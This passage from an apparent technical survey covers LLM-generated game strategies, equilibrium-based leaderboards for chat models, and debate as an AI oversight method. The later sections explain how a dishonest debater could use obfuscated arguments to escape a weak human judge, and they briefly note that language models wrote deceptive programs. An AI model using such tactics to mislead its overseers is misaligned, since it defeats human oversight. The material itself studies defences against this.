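$$R(\pi) = \frac{1}{43}\sum_b u(\pi,b), \qquad E(\pi) = -\min_b u(\pi,b), \qquad A(\pi) = R(\pi) - E(\pi)$$

*Population return* $R$ is the agent's average return against all the bots. *Within-population exploitability* $E$ is its loss to the bot that beats it most heavily. The *aggregate score* $A$ is $R - E$. Greenberg has a return of 288, an exploitability of 4 and an aggregate of 284.5. Always playing rock gives −610, 1,000 and −1,610.

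The CSRO rows in this table score the equilibrium mixture of programs after the last round:

| Method | Return | Exploitability | Aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve, from descriptions | 50.5 | 25.2 ± 20.3 | 25.4 |
| Linear refinement, from code | 159.8 | 37.7 ± 10.6 | 122.1 |
| Linear refinement, from descriptions | 99.3 | 31.6 ± 12.4 | 67.7 |
| No refinement, from descriptions | 130.2 | 66.7 ± 25.9 | 63.5 |
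| PSRO with a neural oracle | −108.9 | 423.2 ± 28.0 | −532.1 |
| Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters), predicting moves | 193.2 | 67.2 | 126.0 |

The Gemma model reads the previous moves as text, predicts the opponent's next move and plays the counter to it. Its aggregate is about the same as the best CSRO version's, but it needs 1,000 model calls per match. Linear refinement needs at most 220 calls to write all 20 programs from code, and the finished programs run without any model calls.

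PSRO with a neural oracle is a weak baseline here because it did much worse than a player that moves at random, which has an aggregate of −9.3.

### Why average return and exploitability pull apart

Random play earns nothing from weak opponents. Against a bot that plays scissors 60% of the time and rock and paper 20% each, always playing rock earns $0.6 - 0.2 = 0.4$ per throw, or 400 per match. But always playing rock loses almost every throw to the bot that beats its opponent's last move. Any strategy that departs from the even mixture to beat one opponent can lose to another.

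A program can limit the danger by tracking its results and returning to random play when it starts to lose. Greenberg has a high return and low exploitability against these 43 bots, but it might still lose to an opponent built to beat it. When Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues trained reinforcement-learning agents against each bot separately, the bots' average measured exploitability rose from 316 to 420, so the within-population score is only a lower bound on a bot's exploitability.

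PSRO rewards the oracle for beating the current equilibrium, and weak programs soon drop out of it. Learning to beat a bot that always plays rock then adds almost nothing to a new program's score. Hennes and colleagues give this as the reason for AlphaEvolve's low exploitability. It also helps explain the low return, because a stronger search follows PSRO's objective more closely, and that objective doesn't include winning heavily against poor players.

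AlphaEvolve's lead in exploitability is uncertain, though. Its average comes from only three runs, according to the paper's appendix. If the ± figures are standard errors, the published mean, spread and minimum are consistent with exploitabilities of about 3, 7 and 66. In that case, the 43 bots could barely exploit the strategies from two of the runs, but they exploited the strategy from the third more than they exploited linear refinement's strategies on average.

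### What a verbal summary loses

The scores of 122.1 from code and 67.7 from descriptions seem to show that a summary discards useful detail. But the code version saw only the five opponents with the largest weights, while the description version had no such filter. The appendix allows comparisons that change only one thing:

| Opponents in the prompt | Refinement | Aggregate from code | Aggregate from descriptions |
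|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | Linear | 84.5 ± 26.1 | 67.7 ± 21.4 |
| Five largest weights | Linear | 122.1 ± 9.8 | −44.3 ± 105.7 |
| Above a minimum weight | Linear | −125.8 ± 101.6 | −26.4 ± 54.2 |
| No filter | None | −54.3 ± 118.7 | 63.5 ± 11.4 |
| Five largest weights | None | 30.9 ± 51.0 | 55.8 ± 40.0 |
| Above a minimum weight | None | 7.4 ± 45.0 | 46.9 ± 48.9 |

Descriptions do better than code in four of the six rows. If we again treat the ± figures as standard errors, each of the six differences is less than twice its standard error. Five runs per version are too few to show whether code or a description is the better input.

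It does show that the oracle needs some information about its opponents. Without that information or any refinement, the aggregate score fell to −478.9 ± 70.2, because at least one bot beat the resulting programs by hundreds of points.

Showing the model an opponent's code instead of a summary could plausibly help or hurt. A summary such as "Predicts the next move from recent patterns" leaves out how many moves the opponent looks back and how it breaks ties, and a precise counter may depend on both. But Hennes and colleagues suggest that a large body of code is hard to respond to in a single attempt, and that a summary makes this more manageable. They think code helps mainly when the model can revise its program. The first two rows of the table fit that idea, but the third doesn't.

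### Reading the programs

The best single program had a return of 238.3, which would have placed it between second and third among the competition bots. Some of that return is probably luck, since Hennes and colleagues picked the program from many by its score against the same bots. Its code shows that it runs 32 predictors of the opponent's next move. After each throw, it multiplies every predictor's score by 0.985 and adds 1 if the prediction was right. Each predictor then votes with a weight equal to the fifth power of its score.

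A predictor that is always right settles at a score of $1/(1-0.985) \approx 67$, and one that is right a third of the time, the rate expected from chance, settles at about 22. Three times the score gives $3^5 = 243$ times the vote, so one predictor that is always right outvotes 31 that are right only by chance. A reader can work this out from the program's code, but not from the weights of a neural network or from a prompt that tells a model to look for patterns.

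Reading the code also reveals mistakes. The predictor described in the program's comments as the most critical guesses which of five methods the opponent is using to predict the program's moves. For one of the five, the program stores its data under one kind of label and looks it up under another, so the predictor returns nothing.

The comments in the best poker program describe a strategy reduced to a single "bravery" parameter, but the printed code has no such parameter. Hennes and colleagues' extended abstract lists dynamic "bravery" parameters among the things found by inspecting the generated code, though they may have seen them in a different program. A language model can mislabel a strategy, as it did with the "submissive" messages in the fruit game, but when the strategy is a program, a reader can check the label against the code.

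*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) studies games in which players submit programs instead of actions, and each program can read the others' code. A program can, for example, cooperate only with opponents whose code shows that they will cooperate in return, which makes new equilibria possible. The language models in the study wrote both cooperative and deceptive programs. In CSRO, the oracle may read the opponents' code before it writes a program, but during a match the programs see only moves.

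### Repeated poker

Leduc hold'em is a poker game with six cards: two jacks, two queens and two kings. Each player gets one private card and bets before and after one shared card appears. Hennes and colleagues used matches of 100 hands, long enough for a program to learn its opponent's habits. They used only three test opponents: a near-equilibrium strategy from CFR+ (a faster variant of counterfactual regret minimization), a player that always calls, and a player that folds whenever it can.

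| Method | Against CFR+ | Against always call | Against always fold | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | −4.4 | 110.3 | 42.0 | 49.3 |
| Linear refinement | −9.8 | 83.8 | 57.3 | 43.8 |
| No refinement | −19.6 | 99.7 | 41.0 | 40.4 |
| PSRO with a neural oracle | −58.4 | 57.7 | 40.7 | 13.3 |
| CFR+ | 0.0 | 62.1 | 57.4 | 39.8 |

AlphaEvolve had the highest aggregate score, 44.9, compared with 39.8 for CFR+, 34.0 for linear refinement and 20.7 for no refinement. Most of its advantage over CFR+ came from games against the opponent that always calls. CFR+ plays the same way against every opponent, while the programs can adapt to the one they face.

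The best program estimates how often its opponent folds when it raises. Suppose the pot holds 4 units, a raise costs 4, and the program has a 20% chance of winning if the cards are shown. Checking is worth $0.2 \times 4 = 0.8$. If the opponent calls the raise, the pot grows to 12 and raising is worth $0.2 \times 12 - 4 = -1.6$. If the opponent folds, raising is worth 4. The program therefore bluffs when its estimate of how often the opponent folds exceeds about 43%.

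The exploitability figures are harder to interpret than in rock-paper-scissors. Every method did worst against CFR+, so AlphaEvolve's exploitability of 4.4 is just its loss to that opponent. But a fixed equilibrium strategy doesn't adapt to exploit its opponent's weaknesses, so an exploitable player can break even against it, just as always playing rock breaks even against an equal mix of rock, paper and scissors. A small loss to CFR+ therefore shows only that the programs avoid serious mistakes, not how they would do against an opponent trained to beat them.

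### Redesigning the solver

A language model can also rewrite the part of PSRO that chooses the mixture. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) had AlphaEvolve edit the code of PSRO's solvers and keep the versions that reached the lowest exploitability in four training games. The resulting solver was complicated, and two of its mechanisms slightly hurt performance on other games.

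The researchers then wrote a simpler solver by hand. It uses regret matching, but compares each strategy's payoff with the plain average payoff of the listed strategies instead of the current mixture's payoff. It ranked in the top three on all 18 games and did slightly better than the original on games outside the training set. Both solvers came from a single evolutionary run, and the tests used exact payoffs and exact best responses, which aren't available for conversations.

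### From programs to dialogue

In these experiments, a rock-paper-scissors program receives two moves per throw and returns one, but a negotiator has to answer arbitrary text with text. A program can do that only by using fixed templates or calling a language model, and the calls bring back the expense and unpredictability that code avoided. Strategies written in natural language can respond to messages that nobody planned for, but every response requires a model call. The prose policies of Shen and colleagues incur this expense even in games with fixed rules, because a model has to read the policy and choose an action at every step.

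Linear refinement and AlphaEvolve also depend on many reliable scores. In open dialogue, these scores may have to come from a judge, and such a persistent search could exploit the judge's errors. The stopping rule would have to change too, because a payoff of zero has no special meaning when both sides can gain from a deal.

Gemini's training data probably included discussions of rock-paper-scissors strategies, as Hennes and colleagues acknowledge. Like Iocaine Powder, whose code has been public for years, the best program uses many predictors, including some that try to outguess the opponent's predictions. Hennes and colleagues argue that the model still had to respond to a new mixture of opponents each round. A test on an invented game with no published strategies would show how much the oracle depends on strategies from its training data.

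Programs could handle part of a negotiation, such as computing the offers, as the solver does in the GLEE competition entry. An oracle could rewrite such an offer rule as code, and an analyst could test it with little compute in matches without messages. The results would hold for real negotiations only if the wording of messages had little effect on which offers the other side accepts.

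## Rating chat models as a game between prompts and models

Analysts can also use a payoff table to rank the strategies in it, as the Michigan team did with its negotiators. Public leaderboards rank chat models from a much larger set of comparisons. On Chatbot Arena, for example, users submit any prompt and vote for the better of two models' answers, and the votes determine each model's rating. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, show that repeated prompts can distort such ratings. They propose rating models at the equilibrium of a game in which both prompts and models are strategies.

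### Elo ratings and repeated prompts

The Elo system, which Arpad Elo devised for chess, gives each player a number $r$ and predicts results from the difference between two numbers. The predicted probability that $i$ beats $j$ is

$$\hat p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_j - r_i)/400}}$$

A 400-point lead therefore corresponds to a predicted win rate of about 91%. After each match, player $i$'s rating changes by $\eta\,(S - \hat p_{ij})$, where $S$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and $\eta$ is usually 16 or 32. If two equally rated players meet and $\eta$ is 32, the winner gains 16 points and the loser drops 16.

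*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows that Elo ratings settle when each player's average predicted win rate equals its actual one. If every pair meets equally often, Elo therefore ranks players by average win rate, which depends on which opponents are included.

Suppose model A always beats model B at writing and translation, and B always beats A at coding. With one prompt for each task, A wins two comparisons out of three and leads by 120 points. If someone then submits the coding prompt eight times instead of once, B wins eight comparisons out of ten and leads by 241 points, although neither model has changed.

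### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed a remedy called *Nash averaging*. One player picks a model and the other picks a task. The model's score on the task is the first player's gain and the second player's loss. Each model's rating is its average score against the equilibrium mixture of tasks. With 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the example looks like this:

| | Writing | Translation | Coding |
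|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| B | −1 | −1 | 1 |

In equilibrium, the task player picks the coding prompt half the time, and both models get a rating of 0. If the coding prompt appears eight times, the task player still picks coding half the time in total, split among the eight copies, so the ratings don't change.

Equilibrium alone doesn't determine how the other half is divided between writing and translation. Balduzzi and colleagues choose the maximum-entropy equilibrium, as the Michigan study did. This equilibrium is always unique in two-player zero-sum games because any mixture of two equilibria is also an equilibrium, as *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) explains.

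A and B tie even though A is better at two of the three tasks, because writing and translation have identical columns and Nash averaging counts them as one task. Nash averaging compares tasks only by their payoffs, so even tasks that require different work can count as copies. If a third model wrote well and translated badly, the two columns would differ and the tasks would no longer be copies.

In *Deviation Ratings*, Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025) object that Nash averaging tests models against the hardest tasks. If all the models completely failed the same task, the task player would always pick it, and the models would tie.

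### King, rebel and prompt

Liu and colleagues avoid this by adding a second model player, so that the game can reward prompts for telling models apart instead of for being hard. A language-model judge compares the two models' answers:

| Player | Chooses | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| King | A model | From −1 to 1, depending on how strongly the judge prefers the king's answer |
| Rebel | A model | The negative of the king's payoff, or −1 if both chose the same model |
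| Prompt | A prompt | The king's payoff without its sign |

If the judge slightly prefers the rebel's answer, the king gets −½, and the rebel and the prompt player get ½ each. The penalty for choosing the king's model keeps both sides from always using the same model, in which case no prompt would make any difference.

The rating of a strategy $a$ for player $i$ is what that player would gain by switching to it from the equilibrium $x$:

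$$\text{rating}(a) = u_i(a, x_{-i}) - u_i(x)$$

A model's published rating is its rating as king, which is the king's average payoff with that model minus the king's average payoff in equilibrium. If those averages are −0.15 and 0.10, the model is rated −0.25. This is the negative of the regret that the Michigan team used to score its agents, so no rating can be above zero in an exact equilibrium.

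### Simulated developers chasing a rating

To study how a rating system influences development, Liu and colleagues simulated models and prompts as lists of numbers, one per skill. A model's numbers are its abilities, and a prompt's numbers are the weights it puts on each skill. In each round, a developer adds a new model that takes first place in the ranking. In one version, each round also adds a prompt chosen from 64 random ones, which is the prompt that separates the models most on average in the Elo condition and the one with the highest equilibrium rating in the equilibrium condition.

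Over 32 trials, developers who maximised Elo specialised in whichever skills were most common in the original prompts. Adding prompts made the specialisation worse. Under equilibrium ratings, the models improved across skills.

If the average prompt puts a weight of 0.6 on coding and 0.4 on writing, an extra point of coding ability raises a model's average score by 0.6, while an extra point of writing ability raises it by 0.4. Every developer who wants a higher Elo rating therefore works on coding. In the equilibrium game, once the leading models are equally good at coding, coding prompts no longer distinguish between them, so the prompt player switches to prompts that test writing, and developers then work on writing too.

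The simulated developers try only to raise their rating, and every skill is equally easy for them to improve. The simulation has no users, so it doesn't show whether the well-rounded models would serve people better.

### Seventeen models on 500 prompts

Liu and colleagues ran a test on real answers from 17 models to the 500 prompts in arena-hard-v0.1, a set chosen to separate leading models. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged every pair of answers eight times, four times in each order, for a total of 544,000 verdicts. They then added up to 500 copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro itself did badly.

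Before the copies were added, the equilibrium rankings were close to the Elo ranking, with a few models moving by one or two places. With 250 copies, Gemini 1.5 Pro fell well down the Elo ranking, but it stayed first in the Nash ranking even with all 500. A second version of the method, based on a coarse correlated equilibrium, was equally unaffected and ranked Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo tied for first.

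Gemini's first place is weak evidence of its quality, because Gemini was also the judge, and Liu and colleagues warn that it may have favoured its own answers. The test of whether adding copies changes the ranking is still sound, because the judge was the same before and after.

### Choosing among many equilibria

This game isn't zero-sum, and it has many equilibria, which differ on which model is best. Liu and colleagues list 80 in which no player randomises. These use only five prompts. The king is Gemini 1.5 Pro on two of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two and Gemini 1.5 Flash on one. Such an equilibrium arises whenever one model's answer to a prompt gets the top score against all 16 rivals. The rebel then loses whatever it does, and the king and the prompt player already have the highest possible payoff. A leaderboard based on such an equilibrium would rank models by their answers to a single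 prompt.

The team instead uses the *limiting logit equilibrium*. The calculation starts with every player choosing at random, gradually makes the players more responsive to payoffs, and follows the solution as it shifts. The researchers also searched for other equilibria with different ratings and found 127. In a simulation where players held different beliefs about which equilibrium the others would use, the limiting logit equilibrium was the least risky. That is a good reason for a player to choose it but a weaker reason for a leaderboard to do so, because no real king or rebel has to guess what the others will do.

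### How copying a strategy changes the equilibrium

The starting point of the calculation matters, and copies can shift it. Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. The table shows one driver's payoffs:

| Own strategy | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 0 | −1 |
| Go straight | 1 | −12 |

Like the firm-or-soft game, Chicken has a mixed equilibrium, in which each driver goes straight one time in twelve, and two lopsided ones. Now list "go straight" more than once for each driver, as if it were an instruction with several paraphrases. The table gives the highest total entropy of the two drivers' strategies in each equilibrium:

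| Times "go straight" is listed | Mixed equilibrium | Lopsided equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.574 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.689 | 0.693 |
| 3 | 0.757 | 1.099 |

The driver who always goes straight can now split that choice among several identical strategies, which counts as extra entropy. With one duplicate, the maximum-entropy rule switches to a lopsided equilibrium. The two moves had equal ratings before, but going straight is now rated −11 for one driver and 0 for the other.

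*Affinity entropy*, the measure that Liu and colleagues introduce, doesn't count the spread within a group of copies. For exact copies, and with the setting used in the experiments, it reduces to

$$H(x) = 1 - \sum_c x_c^2$$

where $x_c$ is the total probability of group $c$. With "swerve" and two copies of "go straight", an even split over the three gives $1 - \tfrac19 - \tfrac49 \approx 0.44$. Half on swerving and half on going straight gives 0.5, the maximum, however the second half is divided. The path to the equilibrium therefore begins in the same place no matter how many copies are listed. In the test with 17 models, the rankings did change with the number of copies when the team used ordinary entropy instead.

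### Paraphrases and other near copies

Strategies written in natural language are rarely exact copies of each other. "Be assertive" and "be forceful" may amount to the same strategy, but a model will write slightly different messages for each, so their payoffs will differ slightly. An oracle that keeps proposing synonyms will fill the payoff table with near-duplicates.

Affinity entropy can in principle handle partial similarity. It gives two strategies a similarity of $\exp(-D/4\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is the average squared difference between their payoffs and a larger $\sigma$ makes the same difference count for less. But the experiments used a $\sigma^2$ of one millionth. If two prompts get identical verdicts except for a half-point difference in one of the eight verdicts on one of the 136 pairs of models, their similarity is only about 0.001, so they count as separate prompts. A larger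 $\sigma$ would merge more paraphrases, but would also start to merge prompts that test different skills.

Liu and colleagues tested near copies by adding up to 1,000 hostile prompts with payoffs randomly changed by up to 0.01. The equilibrium rankings shifted only gradually, while the Elo rankings became steadily more skewed. This is encouraging, but the guarantee does not cover near copies.

Voting theory has the same gap. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) explains that candidates are clones if no voter ranks anyone else between them. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (2026) finds that guarantees for perfect clones generally fail for approximate ones, although two of the voting rules it examines often work well on real data. It is still an open question whether any sensible rule can give a useful guarantee for approximate clones.

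The similarity formula can also merge prompts that it should keep apart, because it compares only the prompt player's payoffs. In the example with models A and B, the coding prompt and the writing prompt both separate the models completely, so the prompt player earns the same from each. The formula therefore treats the two prompts as copies and doesn't determine how weight is divided between them, even though that division decides whether A or B is ahead. Such a match in payoffs is unlikely with 17 models, and comparing all three players' payoffs would prevent the mistaken merge.

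### Repetition as demand

A prompt may appear 500 times because someone is manipulating the leaderboard, or because 500 people need help with the same thing. A rating that is invariant to copies ignores the repetition in both cases. If nine in ten users want help with writing, the average is a better guide for them than a rating under which A and B tie. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring repeated votes goes against the spirit of voting theory, but argue that a leaderboard open to anyone's prompts needs this protection against manipulation.

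A small set of prompts that separate the strongest models largely determines the equilibrium ratings, and these prompts may be unusual. Some may separate the models only because the judge made a mistake, since a wrong verdict of 1 earns the prompt player as much as a correct one.

Equilibrium ratings are also harder to explain than a win rate such as "wins 60% of comparisons", because a rating of −0.25 depends on a mixture of prompts and rivals that few readers will ever see. The method can, however, break down each rating by opponent. In the coarse correlated version, for example, each of the top three models gained most from comparisons with its own family, while comparisons with Mistral and Llama models lowered its rating.

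### Later rating methods

Marris and colleagues, who include several of the same DeepMind researchers, avoid selecting an equilibrium. They look for the coarse correlated equilibrium that players would lose most by leaving. More exactly, they minimize the largest gain from any deviation, fix the ratings of the strategies at that minimum, and repeat for the rest. In the firm-or-soft game, this gives the coin flip, and both strategies are rated −1 because committing to either one lowers a negotiator's average payoff by 1. Adding exact copies of a strategy never changes these *deviation ratings*.

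The method needs every model's result on every task, but Chatbot Arena compares only two models on each prompt, so Marris and colleagues used LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o tied for first, and each was especially good at certain tasks. The tie is a fair summary of the data but doesn't help a buyer choose among the four models.

*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the Arena votes themselves. A *maximal lottery* is an equilibrium of the two-player game in which each side picks a model and the voters' preferences set the payoffs. Adding copies of a model does not affect it, but adding copies of a prompt can, because they change the vote totals.

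Khalaf and colleagues show that the lottery is also sensitive to who votes. On the pooled votes it selected only Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did noticeably worse in some languages. For the five most disputed pairs of models, two randomly chosen language groups disagreed about which model was better 42% to 47% of the time. Their *robust lottery* maximises the worst result over different weightings of the groups. When any weighting is allowed, it divides the probability among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. The size of each group then has no effect, so flooding the site with ordinary English prompts would achieve little. Someone could still distort the result by changing the mix of prompts within a language.

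In *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning*, Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026) compute a separate equilibrium for each context, such as a prompt, a task or a group of users. This partly answers the objection about ordinary use, because someone who needs help with writing can look at the ratings for writing. Their method estimates the missing comparisons from partial votes and corrects for some of the error in those estimates. It also adds a penalty that makes the equilibrium unique and keeps small payoff errors from changing it much. Anyone who wants a single overall ranking must still decide how much weight to give each context.

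## What debate as an oversight method assumes about equilibrium

The rating games for chat models need a judge who can tell which of two answers is better. For some tasks, such as checking a very long proof or a large program, no person may be able to do that unaided. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, who then picks a winner. They hoped a judge much weaker than the debaters could find the true answer this way. Their argument depends on an equilibrium in which the systems answer honestly because no other strategy wins more often, even if the judge couldn't spot a lie alone.

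### Debate as a zero-sum game

Two agents play a zero-sum game in which they receive the same question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a judge then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The agents usually defend opposite answers but may give the same one, so neither has to argue for a falsehood. The debates take place during training, and the trained system can afterwards answer without one.

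In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The judge only has to settle the last point in dispute, rather than compare everything about the two places.

The central assumption is that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If this is true, a false answer loses to a capable opponent and a true one doesn't, so lying doesn't pay in equilibrium. In the simplest version, Alice picks an answer and Bob can only respond. Her payoffs are:

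| Alice's answer | Bob refutes lies | Bob never refutes |
|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | 1 |
| False | −1 | 1 |

Alice tells the truth in every Nash equilibrium, because if she ever lied, Bob would gain by refuting her. But in one of these equilibria Bob never refutes anything, so he would not challenge Alice if she started to lie. Irving and colleagues worry that training could cycle, with both agents becoming honest, forgetting how to point out lies, and then losing to an agent that has gone back to lying. They also acknowledge that real systems will only approximate optimal play, and that agents may be less honest near an equilibrium than at one.

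### What a weak judge could decide

To estimate how much a debate can achieve, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm $H$ that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, such a judge can solve the problems in the class P. If one agent supplies an answer with supporting evidence and the judge only checks it, they can solve the problems in NP. If a second agent may reply, the judge can settle questions of the form "is there a statement $x$ that survives every reply $y$?" Further rounds extend the pattern:

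$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots) = 1$$

Alice has a winning strategy if she has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a next statement, and so on until the judge finds in her favour. When the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

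The proof assumes that both debaters play perfectly, with unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect trained systems to solve all of PSPACE. The result shows that, in principle, debate can settle questions that the judge couldn't settle alone.

They illustrate it by counting prime numbers. A small case shows the method. There are six primes from 1 to 16, but Alice claims seven. Each round, she must split her count between two halves of the range, and Bob picks the half where she is lying:

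| Range | True count | Alice's claim | Her split | Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 6 | 7 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 2 | 3 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 1 | 2 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 0 | 1 | 1 for 15, 0 for 16 | 15 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 15 is prime. The judge checks four additions and tests one number, finds that $15 = 3 \times 5$, and rules against her. For a range up to $2^{100}$, the debate would take 100 rounds, and the judge would still test only one number.

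The judge may not need to read most of the transcript. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers a calculation by a network of simple logic gates. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob names one that she got wrong. With about a million gates, the judge reads 23 bits, of which 20 identify Bob's gate and three give that gate's value and its two inputs. More generally, for any question that debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. This result also assumes all-powerful debaters.

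That assumption matters in the prime-counting debate. Bob can pick the false half each time only if he knows the true counts, and for a range up to $2^{100}$ he may have no practical way to find them.

### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported a problem they found while testing debate rules with people. A dishonest debater could often build what they call an *obfuscated argument*, which both sides knew was wrong somewhere but in which neither could find the error.

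Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime, arguing that it has no prime factor below some number $X$ and none above $X$. The honest debater knows that at least one of these two claims is false but can't say which, because anyone who could do so for every $X$ could factor the number.

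The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the proof that the quick test works, claiming it must contain a mistake somewhere. In both cases, the judge sees a long argument that one debater trusts, while the other suspects a flaw but hasn't found it. Any step the judge checks will be correct in the honest argument and almost always correct in the dishonest one.

Barnes and Christiano didn't think this trick would defeat debate, since a judge might see that finding a factor is much harder than finding a mistake in a short proof. They were more worried about their physics questions, and thought such arguments were possible for all of them. To construct one, a debater repeatedly supports the answer with a plausible subclaim that has about an even chance of being true if the answer is false. Some of these subclaims will be false, and the debater can build on them without having to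 know which ones they are.

Random checks are much more likely to expose a false conclusion if many steps must be wrong to produce it. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one wrong step is enough to ruin it. A random check finds that step 0.1% of the time. If at least 100 steps had to be wrong, 22 random checks would find one of them about 90% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can be trusted only for arguments that are small or can survive many wrong steps, unless debaters can reliably find flaws by some cleverer method.

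Obfuscation changes the equilibrium. With unlimited computing power, Bob's best response to a lie is to expose it. But if no strategy he can run finds the flaw, lying may do as well as honesty or better. The original theorem would still be true, but it assumes unlimited computing power, which no real debater has.

### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by requiring Alice to write out every step of her reasoning in a form that a person could check. Bob either accepts the reasoning or points to a step, and the judge checks only that step. Bob can find a flaw without solving a hard problem, because each step is small and he can go through them all.

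"Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate" proves that the honest side can win with a polynomial amount of work, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements needed doesn't grow with the length of the reasoning. In game-theoretic terms, honesty is a *dominant strategy*, meaning it does at least as well as any alternative, whatever the opponent does.

People disagree, so the paper also treats human judgements as random. In its example, Alice reviews studies of caffeine and learning and excludes one as flawed. She must state what share of human raters would agree with her, say three quarters. If Bob objects, raters vote on that study, and Alice loses if the share who agree is too far from her figure.

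This version requires that small errors have only a limited effect on the final answer. If the probability of each human verdict changes by at most $\delta$, the probability of the final answer must change by at most $K\delta$, for some modest $K$. The number of judgements grows with $K^2$, so it is constant when $K$ is, but it can still be huge. With the settings in the printed protocol and $K = 1$, the judge must check Alice's figure to within 1/600, which takes about 20 million samples for one disputed step. A tighter analysis could probably reduce this number, but as stated the result is about growth rates and isn't a practical design.

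The method also requires a complete argument that people could check and that is short enough for debaters to write. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument people could check can be far too long to write, even when the AI's calculation is short. The debaters can then explore only part of the argument, which makes obfuscation possible again.

### Betting against the estimator

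Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the recursive structure but no longer ask Bob to locate the flaw. Alice, the *prover*, makes the argument. Bob, the *estimator*, only says how likely its parts are to be true:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives his own probability that the answer is yes. Alice earns more when the two agree.
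2. Alice splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob gives probabilities for them, including how they depend on each other.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. They split that subclaim in the same way. Alice gains if Bob's new estimates differ from his old one in the direction she named, and loses if they differ in the other direction.
5. At the last level, the human judge's verdict replaces Bob's new estimates.

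Suppose Alice's argument has ten subclaims, exactly one is false, and neither side knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true and says that exactly one must be false, so he can reject the conclusion without locating the error. If Alice picks a subclaim and bets that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 otherwise. Her average gain is $0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0$, so she does not benefit from the obfuscation.

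But Bob could say the same about ten true subclaims. Alice would then gain only 0.1 from whichever one she picked, even though Bob would be completely wrong about her conclusion. To prevent this, the honest prover needs a *stable* argument. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$.

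One example is the claim that most of 99 papers support some finding. If 66 do, at least 17 of them would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so $\rho = 66/17$, or about 4. If only 50 do, a single mistake overturns it, and $\rho = 50$. If each supporting paper has a 1% chance of error, the chance that the majority is wrong is at most about 4% in the first case but could reach 50% in the second.

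Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two things about this protocol:

- *An honest prover can win.* If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable, she earns at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on average against any estimator, where $d$ is the number of levels.
- *A dishonest prover can't profit much on average.* For every strategy of Alice's there is an estimator, with computing needs not too far above hers, that limits her average payoff over all questions to about $1/\rho^{d+1}$ times the share she answers correctly.

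An estimator can limit a dishonest prover even when her argument is unstable, but the protocol then also rejects true arguments that are unstable. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier version, which had defined stability differently.

The equilibrium is a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. Here Alice commits and Bob responds, because the proof constructs a different Bob for each Alice. In every approximate equilibrium of this kind, Alice answers nearly all questions correctly, provided she nearly always has a stable argument with subclaims she can answer. However, the procedure for constructing Bob can't be run, because each step needs the correct answers. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but training would have to find him.

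### Rejecting fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a protocol that restores the stronger guarantee. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states an answer to each. Bob can win at once by showing that the conclusion is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument. The debate then moves to that subclaim, and the process repeats until the judge checks the last one.

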